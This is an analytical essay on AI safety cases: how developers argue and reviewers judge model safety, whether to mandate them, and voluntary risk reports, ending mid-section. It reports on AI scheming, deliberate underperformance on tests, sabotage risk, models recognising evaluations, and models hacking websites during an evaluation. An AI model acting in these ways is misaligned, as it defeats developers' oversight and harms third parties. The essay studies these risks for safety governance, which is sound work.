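# Building AI assurance capacity without mandatory safety cases

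## What safety cases are and what skill in judging them consists of

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965, and the rail, defence, petrochemical and aerospace industries took it up later. Since 2024, researchers, government institutes and AI companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for these models, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026)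 calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what "safe enough" means. In the paper's example, the risk is unacceptable if, in any year, the system has a one in ten million chance or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as which model it covers, with which safeguards, who can use it and for how long. The argument breaks the objective into subclaims that together imply it. The evidence is whatever bears on those subclaims, including test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer works. The developer has to explain why these results, in this setting, add up to an acceptable risk, so test results or a checklist of good practices alone are not a safety case.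 Until the developer has explained this, the reader should presume that the system is unsafe.

Early AI safety cases mostly rest on an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The developer names the capabilities the harm would require, argues that a model without them could not do serious damage, and tests for them. The developer then doesn't have to predict what a model would do with a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro takes this form and concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind's researchers argue that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it were both very stealthy and aware of its own situation, and they report tests on which Gemini fell short.

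Inability arguments are getting harder to make. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having dangerous capabilities around known chemical and biological weapons. It still judged the model to be below the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

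### Learning with or without a mandate

If nobody can write a complete safety case, much of the reason for writing an incomplete one is what people learn by doing it. Some researchers conclude that governments should require safety cases early, even poor ones, so that developers and regulators get the practice. Legislators have an interest in the matter too. The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in AI oversight. But if the aim is learning, must the law require the document? Five other routes might build the same skill:

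- voluntary safety case sketches and risk reports, which developers and researchers write without a legal duty to do so;
- testing agreements, under which a developer lets a government body test its models;
- transparency-report laws, which require a developer to publish an account of a model, its risks and how it assessed them;
- funding for research into how to evaluate models;
- structured access, which gives outsiders controlled use of a model, its internals or company information.

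Comparing these routes with a mandate requires some idea of what the skill is.

### What reviewers and developers have to do

A reviewer is anyone who judges a safety argument from outside the team that wrote it, such as a regulator, an auditor, an outside evaluator or an internal review team. The reviewer checks whether the subclaims, if true, imply the objective, and judges how well the evidence supports each subclaim. The reviewer also verifies selected pieces of evidence, for instance by rerunning a test, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers start at a disadvantage in all these tasks. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, points out that the people who write a case may assume its reviewers know the system as well as they do.

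*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair picture of the work. Six people, some of them new to safety cases, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, so they bear on deliberate sabotage only by analogy, but they show that ordinary oversight can miss a ruinous change, and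 DeepMind's argument depends on oversight catching such changes. A reviewer who knew logic but not the history of such incidents might have missed this weakness.

The same reviewers asked whether each test result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. DeepMind's researchers had listed several ways their argument might fail, but had neither estimated these remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

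Developers need other abilities, because they set the objective, build the argument, gather the evidence and update the case after release. Buhl and colleagues advise them to start while the model is still in development, because a rough argument shows which evidence is missing while there is time to get it. After release, a developer whose case relies on a safeguard blocking a certain share of harmful requests has to track the share it actually blocks, and should revise the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguard. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have neglected this side of the work. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they stay in the air during tests. If they are right, a developer who writes a good document in the week before release has practised only a small part of the job.

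### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and claims that it does not help novices with a specified harmful task. This claim would be hard to sustain for the strongest models of 2026, but it makes the simplest example. The developer recruits 80 novices and gives them a harmless stand-in for the task. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the model. In the group without the model, 4 of 40 succeed, compared with 6 of 40 in the group with it. The developer reports "no significant effect" and concludes that the model does not help.

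The success rates are 10% and 15%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 7.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −9 to +19. "Not significant" here means only that this interval includes zero. It also includes +15, an effect that would raise novices' success rate from 10% to 25%. Comparing how likely the result would be under each possibility, as the DeepMind reviewers did, also shows how weak the evidence is. Assuming the 10% baseline is exactly right, the probability of six successes in 40 is about 11% if the model makes no difference and about 5% if it raises the rate to 25%. The result is therefore only about twice as likely with no help from the model as with a large effect.

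A reviewer could do much of the job properly and still miss this. The logic is sound, because a model that does not help novices adds no risk of this kind when released. Rerunning the analysis also gives the same numbers. Catching the flaw requires judging how well the evidence supports the subclaim. A good reviewer would ask the developer to state, before the trial, the largest effect it would regard as harmless, and then to test whether the data exclude anything larger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend this method, known as equivalence testing, for trials of harmful "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone who wants to do harm. They argue that in such trials, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The invented trial fails with a limit of 10 points, because the standard version of the test requires the 90% interval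 to stay within the limit and here it reaches +17. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues also want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If that effect is a doubling from 10% to 20%, the developer needs about 325 people in each group.

Whether the trial supports a safety case depends on the objective, though. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. An effect that large would have produced about 20 successes among the 40 people with the model, and the trial is good evidence against it. The same 80-person trial could therefore support one safety case but not another, and a reviewer given only a vague objective cannot tell whether it supports the case under review.

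Real trials have the same difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the rate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues call the trial underpowered and estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Many earlier trials were smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with 30 experts and another with 8 participants, which found "no significant uplift" and "no evidence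 of uplift".

A trial with a wide interval can still be useful. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of Hong's AI group to finish, against 12% of the others. METR (2026), a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, published an account by one of the people who ran the trial. That person reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The choice of task matters as well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems at a computer and found that AI made them about four times as accurate. A developer could pick either kind of task as a stand-in for the real harm. Adding participants would not show whether success or failure at the stand-in tells us anything about that harm, because that depends on the argument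 connecting them.

The problem remains when developers argue from safeguards rather than from inability. A clean test result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 520 test prompts that draw no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, this result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, which is almost no evidence for the lower rate. By the paper's formula, it would take about 4,600 clean prompts to favour the lower rate by ten to one.

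### Why capacity is hard to measure

Assurance capacity means the people, methods and institutions able to produce safety arguments and judge them. A government can easily count its staff, the models they have tested and the documents they have received, but all three could grow without it employing anyone who would have caught the flaw in the 80-person trial. It also cannot measure capacity by counting the disasters that reviewers prevent, because such disasters are rare and may not have happened yet.

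Interviews with practitioners in other industries suggest how misleading it can be to count safety cases. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, mostly from sectors such as cars, aviation and defence. All 19 used some form of review, but only five described checking an argument step by step to see whether each conclusion followed. One recalled that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product before it first looked for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. The team then found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about a dozen of which had no easy fix. Anyone counting the organisation's safety cases would have seen steady progress despite these problems. This is one person's recollection, from a sample that the researchers drew from their own contacts.

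It should be possible to measure this skill directly. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment that used 47 documents with planted defects and measured whether a review reported a particular defect. Six sham defects per document served as a check on false matches. The reviewers were AI models and the documents were software designs, so the results are not evidence about regulators, but the same method would work for testing them. One could give reviewers a set of safety arguments, some relying on the 80-person trial and others on an adequate one, and record how many reviewers spot the bad trial and how many object to the good one.

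A different proposal is to test the people who make the decisions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers now write safety cases under so much time pressure, and with so much help from AI, that a coherent safety case no longer proves that anybody understands it. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

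### Legitimation and lock-in

Besides teaching people, a test, review or document can give a company or product credibility, whether or not it is deserved. This credibility is called legitimation. The invented developer could truthfully announce that a controlled trial had found no significant effect, and few customers or legislators would ask for the confidence interval. Feakins and colleagues recall that safety engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

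Lock-in happens when an early format, standard or institution persists after people know of better ones. Suppose that 40 people per group became the customary size for such trials. Companies would budget for that number and contractors would build their services around it. Reviewers who later learned to ask for 325 would be asking everyone to pay several times as much. Buhl and colleagues associate this danger mainly with detailed rules, which are slow to change once written, and they favour safety cases partly because developers stay free to choose their methods. But custom could also lock in a method without a rule.

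## The case for requiring imperfect safety cases early

In October 2024, before any AI company had published a safety case, Buhl and colleagues suggested in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that regulators could require them without having the power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. Regulators would use the safety cases to keep track of the best current safety practice and to write rules for less advanced systems. They would also gain experience reviewing them, and could add enforcement powers later if evidence showed that future models posed serious risks. The paper also proposed provisional review bodies, which would mainly give advice and feedback at first and make decisions later.

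They present the requirement as one option among several. Their recommendations to governments begin with encouraging companies to share safety cases voluntarily, and they ask governments only to consider using safety cases in regulation. Other writers have since outlined how safety cases could become mandatory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes companies first notifying the government of large training runs, later submitting a structured case that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually, perhaps, needing approval before starting a run.

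### From practice to a mandate

One argument for requiring safety cases early is that people learn to write and judge them by doing it. Buhl and colleagues think that writing them is probably essential to progress on methods, and that reviewers build capacity by reviewing. Offshore oil and gas offers some support. The UK made safety cases mandatory there in the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop that regime as a regulator, quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014). Vectra found that some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured and rigorous way until they had to write a safety case. The review covered perceived benefits, so it is better evidence that companies thought they had learned something than that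 accidents fell.

Learners also need real documents. A teacher can plant a flaw in an invented safety case, but real ones are confusing in ways that few teachers would think of, and a reviewer who had practised only on invented cases might not think to ask about those ambiguities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research, or whether its claims covered the model alone or also the tools and memory attached to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

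*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that companies had yet to publish an AI safety case. DeepMind's case and some risk reports have appeared since, but developers have little reason to publish many more. Joshua Clymer, lead author of a 2024 paper on justifying the safety of advanced AI, thinks companies could already write comprehensive safety cases but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. The DeepMind reviewers worried that their own published criticism might discourage developers from sharing more safety cases.

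Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. Suppose ten developers each have a safety argument, five sound and five flawed. Four developers with sound arguments volunteer to submit them, but only one with a flawed argument does. A reviewer who approved everything would be right about four of the five submissions and might look competent. If all ten developers had to submit, the same reviewer would be right only half the time. Even then, nobody would notice the difference unless someone later established which arguments were flawed, and a submission requirement does not ensure that anyone will.

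### What a legal duty would add

A mandate would reach the developers least inclined to volunteer a safety case, and would produce one with every major deployment. The regulator could then compare companies that make similar claims and see how one company's argument changes from model to model.

The law could also give the regulator a right to ask questions, which the DeepMind reviewers lacked. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and commented on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing missing material, such as an analysis of how the model could cause severe harm. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and requested that analysis before going further. To make the right effective, the law would probably have to penalise developers that refuse to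 answer, even if it did not penalise weak arguments.

The workload looks manageable. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. If six developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed one such review, the work would require eight full-time reviewers. Reviewing a complete safety case would take longer, because DeepMind's covered only scheming and the reviewers completed only one round of comments. But a regulator could hire several times as many people and still have a small department.

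It is less clear whether those people would learn more from safety cases than from other regulatory work. Buhl and colleagues point out that officials who write specific rules must work out for themselves which safety practices are adequate. Officials who review developers' arguments can skip that step, so they may come to rely on industry for information and develop less expertise of their own.

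Buhl and colleagues also expect the first safety cases to be somewhat experimental, and say decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods are more robust. They advise developers to start writing safety cases now, but add that regulators may want to wait until they can communicate clearer expectations and standards. They think using safety cases may be inadvisable if the problems of method and review remain unsolved, because people could rely too heavily on biased or unreliable conclusions. This advice is compatible with an early mandate only if a regulator can collect weak safety cases for years without anyone treating them as evidence that the models are safe.

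### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage reproduced in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer that has released a dozen models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption.

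Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described how the military outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few knew it existed. The parties signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found similar faults across military safety cases. The people who wrote them argued that equipment was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, and auditors looked at the process more than the substance.

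Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard of similar problems from a former railway inspector, who said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen's reports began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started. This history is a problem for the idea that practice produces skill, because the armed forces and the railways were required to produce real safety cases and much of the practice they got was in producing paperwork.

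Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. The armed forces kept the format. *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual for military aircraft, uses the Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued against adopting safety case regulation in the US in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In a mailing list discussion among safety engineers about the newspaper article *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. She also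 thought it impossible for regulators to be expert in every kind of argument a company might choose to make. She did not know many people who could review them well, "including myself".

Her other objection was about staffing. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Staffing is a smaller concern for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop the models, but expertise is a larger one. Leveson instead favors specific rules based on past experience, which civil aviation has used to achieve one of the best safety records of any industry. But regulators of frontier AI have little such experience, and Buhl and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say with confidence which precise measures would make a model safe enough.

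### Whether capable review is enough

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but he answers that the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on rigorous challenge by a capable regulator, and he complains that Leveson paid this too little attention. Buhl and colleagues draw the same lesson from other industries. For AI, this answer is nearly circular. Supporters want the mandate to create capable reviewers, but without them it may produce Nimrod-style paperwork.

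One option is to make review bodies provisional, because their mistakes would do less damage while they can only advise. Another is to have reviewers argue the opposite side. The DeepMind reviewers followed a suggestion by Leveson and tried to show that the system was not safe. They wrote three "counter-cases", and in one they argued that nobody had ruled out the model deliberately underperforming on its tests. They found gaps that bear on whether the document could support a deployment decision. The newcomers on the team worked alongside experienced safety engineers, though, so the review's success is better evidence for mixed teams than for a new regulator staffed by beginners. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could similarly commission a third party to write a "risk case", to be read alongside the developer's own document.

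Evidence from other industries cannot show how well any of this would work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) describe what researchers would first have to discover, including the intermediate steps by which safety case methods meet people's needs and what the process looks like when it is going badly.

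### How a weak document becomes a standard

Suppose the developer with the 80-person trial files the first safety case under a new mandate. The regulator has doubts but cannot block the release. A second developer sees the release go ahead and copies the trial. With only these two examples to draw on, the regulator writes guidance that describes a controlled trial with 40 novices per group as current practice. Auditors then check later safety cases against that guidance. What two companies happened to do has become the standard for others, although nobody decided that 40 people per group was enough.

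Buhl and colleagues want early safety cases to inform rules for less advanced systems, and suggest that regulators could keep replacing safety cases with precise rules as frontier AI advances. But they themselves associate such detailed rules with lock-in, and the methods are still unsettled. In 2026 Feakins and colleagues called for a rethink of how researchers build safety cases for AI alignment, so a regulator that had written the methods of 2024 into guidance might now be enforcing some that they criticise. Voluntary formats can also become fixed, but a regulator could at least publish its objections to each safety case, so that a developer that copied the 80-person trial would be repeating a known mistake.

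### Safety cases or transparency first

Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases deserve priority. For an overview posted in January 2026, one researcher emailed people who work on AI safety cases and combined replies from two of them with other experts' published views. The sample is small and informal, but it shows where researchers disagree.

One of the two, who remained anonymous, thought that safety cases should probably be a large focus of AI governance. This person argued that developers want to deploy systems that may be unsafe, so governments should require them to explain why they think the systems are safe enough. The other, Clymer, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, and recalls that working on them drew attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. This supports the argument from practice.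 But Clymer thinks that safety cases require too much work and restrict development too much to be politically viable in the near term. For now, Clymer wants policy to focus on transparency, with companies reporting the risks they observe rather than trying to convince everyone that their systems are safe.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on methods for controlling AI systems that might be hostile, doubts that writing safety cases improves researchers' thinking and, like Leveson, worries that it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Greenblatt also expects companies to fall short of any demanding standard if AI advances quickly. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers one such standard, which might require a company to keep the total existential risk it causes over its lifetime below 0.25%. Greenblatt would prefer risk reports and research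 that could produce clear evidence of danger. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of Greenblatt's, thinks safety researchers spend far too much time on scenarios in which governments and companies are willing to accept serious costs.

Some of these objections apply to a more ambitious proposal than the one Buhl and colleagues made in 2024. A document that cannot block a release is not a restrictive gate, and a regulator can learn from a safety case that falls well short of high assurance. The worry about motivated reasoning does apply, but a legislature could partly address it by requiring each developer to explain how its model might cause serious harm, what the developer has done about each possibility and what it still doesn't know. Reviewers would still get real documents from every developer, and developers would have less reason to start from the conclusion that their models are safe.

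## Learning by writing voluntary safety case sketches and risk reports

Even without a law requiring it, developers can explain how their models might cause serious harm. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several risk reports, which assess the danger from its own models. Researchers have been writing safety case sketches since 2024. In a sketch, which may concern a model that nobody has built, they can suppose that an experiment turns out well and ask whether the argument would then hold. Anthropic's risk reports have to rely on the results the company actually has.

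### What authors can admit

When no approval depends on a document, its writers have less to lose by admitting what they don't know. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, would sabotage work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Its first page states that the report is not "load-bearing". Anthropic had already decided that the model fell below the threshold at which its own policy required an argument about such risks. The report acknowledges that Anthropic might not have drawn out the model's full ability to carry out sabotage. It also discloses that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which Anthropic's sabotage tests rely on. The writers did not think they understood the risk well enough to agree on a probability. A company that needed a regulator's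 approval before a launch would have good reason to word these admissions more cautiously or leave them out.

Publication also invites criticism from people who were not appointed as reviewers. When UK AISI announced its safety case programme in 2024, it noted that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe harm is and which safety methods work. It saw this as a reason to start writing, because public discussion of possible safety cases exposes weaknesses and often prompts new research. Writing can also start years before a regulator would have a real model to review. AISI expected many of the lessons to carry over even if the safety methods changed, though it could not check this in 2024.

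### Sketches for models that did not exist

AISI thought that the models of 2024 could not cause the worst harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were therefore enough for those models. It intended its programme for more advanced future models. The institute planned to write sketches, support others who wrote them, and informally probe the results for gaps. It began working with two AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

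*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is an early example. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, who worked mainly at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, derives stand-in tasks from each, specifies how to test the model on them and connects the results to the main claim. As a template, it contains no results from a real model. A developer who used it would still have to show that the list of attacks was complete enough, and that a model which failed the stand-in tasks would also fail at real attacks. Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in its logic. The template supports one claim, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, directly with evidence and gives no argument for why that evidence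 is enough.

The template's inability argument, like others of its kind, has become harder to make. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer in that position can reuse the template's method for deriving tests but not the template's conclusion.

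In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues sketched three arguments a developer might make: that the model cannot scheme, that it cannot do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. They acknowledged that nobody could yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind these arguments. For instance, a test of whether a model can scheme provides little evidence if the model can deliberately underperform on it. This paper is the clearest case of practice in sketching safety cases carrying over to work on a real model. One of the paper's sixteen authors, David Lindner, later worked on DeepMind's scheming case, whose external reviewers raised the same problem of deliberate underperformance.

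*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, is more speculative. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The safety argument depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the work can tolerate occasional errors. The second claim is the hardest to support. AISI had already warned in 2024 that it was unclear whether debate and similar methods would work for systems more capable than people, and that existing experiments could only approximate that situation. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues list the research problems that remain to be solved before the argument could be convincing.

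Other sketches deal with control, the use of safeguards that would contain a model even if it tried to do harm. The main evidence is usually that a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, failed. AISI points out that this result is reassuring only if the red team was capable and had good reasons to try hard, and that how reassuring it is depends heavily on what the team was allowed to do.

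Writing these documents gave people practice in breaking a claim into parts and noticing which evidence was missing, but a small group got most of that practice. Marie Buhl worked on both the cyber template and the debate sketch, and Tomek Korbak worked on both the cyber template and the scheming sketch. But some of the group worked for a government institute, so the state gained a few people who knew how to build these arguments before any law required one.

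### Whether sketches teach the right habits

Feakins and colleagues study safety assurance, the field that the sketches borrow from, and they think AI researchers have borrowed from it badly. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but there the document comes out of a longer process in which engineers identify hazards, reduce the risk from each one and record what remains. Feakins and colleagues argue that a researcher who applies only the form of the argument to a finished model cannot appeal to the track record of the whole process.

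Their own case study starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two dangerous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and a model's help with weapons of mass destruction. For each event they look for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also show how the reasoning about weapons might go. The training data contain relevant knowledge, and the dataset is too large to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and, because that training is imperfect, adds a second method to catch some of what the first misses. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Someone writing an inability argument would test the model at the end and might never ask about these choices.

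This is a better account of what a developer has to do, and naming the person who accepts the remaining risk would be useful in any safety case. But the evidence comes from published studies of various systems, so the case study doesn't show that any particular model is safe either. It also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. They also note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, in which case it is hard to see what cost would be high enough to justify stopping.

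In partial defence of the sketch writers, AISI never presented its sketches as complete safety cases, and it expected complete ones to include evidence about how the company works. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that later work on safety cases mentions development and risk assessment, though in little detail. Still, writing about finished models gives no practice in changing a model's design during development.

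### Anthropic's risk reports

Risk reports partly avoid this problem because they cover real models and their safeguards. Anthropic described its pilot as practice for obligations it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. It used the name "risk report" because it was describing the level of risk, not arguing that the risk met a standard set in advance.

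The pilot report rested most of its argument on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. For each claim, the report considered whether the model might have fooled the researchers. It then went through nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. In one test, researchers gave the model an ordinary task along with a harmful one to carry out unnoticed. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it could not keep from mentioning the harmful task. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

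METR and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety claims reviewed the report, and both could read the text that Anthropic removed from the public version. Its writers did not accept every criticism, and Anthropic published without waiting for everyone to agree. The company said the exercise had led it to revise its account of the threats substantially and to change parts of its training, partly to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. If that is accurate, it is good evidence that authors can learn from writing a document even when no decision depends on it.

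The pilot also showed how quickly such a document goes out of date. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August 2025 and the final version on 26 October. By then it had released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. Both had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, which suggested that some of the pilot's methods might soon stop working.

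In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that this model, too, was below the threshold at which its policy required a report, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, which had committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It is now committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic still recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety once its models become dangerous enough, but says it cannot promise to follow all its recommendations alone. Because the policy was voluntary, Anthropic was free to replace the demanding requirement it had practised for with a different one.

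Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first full report under the new policy, covered the whole company, including models that only its staff could use. It rated four kinds of catastrophic risk and discussed security and safeguards as well as what the models could do. Anthropic had clearly practised more on some subjects than on others. The part on sabotage, which builds on the pilot, takes up about 45 pages, while the part on automated research and development takes up five. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the shorter part did not adequately support its conclusion.

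Under Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts draft its risk reports. Other staff check the drafts for weak methods and missing evidence, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted final text. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also ask for an outside review.

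Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is the most developed of the series. It defines its terms, sets out the argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, lists ways they might be wrong and includes a review of the argument by Claude. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best public model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in ability. It also disclosed a serious lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

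The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the series but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. This suggests that the August report is not safety-washing, the use of safety documents to appear safer than the evidence warrants, although a company that chooses its own disclosures could still leave out something worse. Thezvi also criticised Anthropic for treating its list of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe as sufficient, when something unexpected could still go wrong. Anthropic also relies on noticing bad behaviour, but thezvi points to an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company missed this until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective check.

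Critics cannot make Anthropic respond. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* concerns the risk that a model with good intentions at launch picks up dangerous goals during use and passes them to other copies, for example through shared code. It says that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos analysed this risk well but left it out of the overall assessment, and it proposes adding the risk to the list of pathways to catastrophe. The August list has no separate entry for it.

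### What other developers publish

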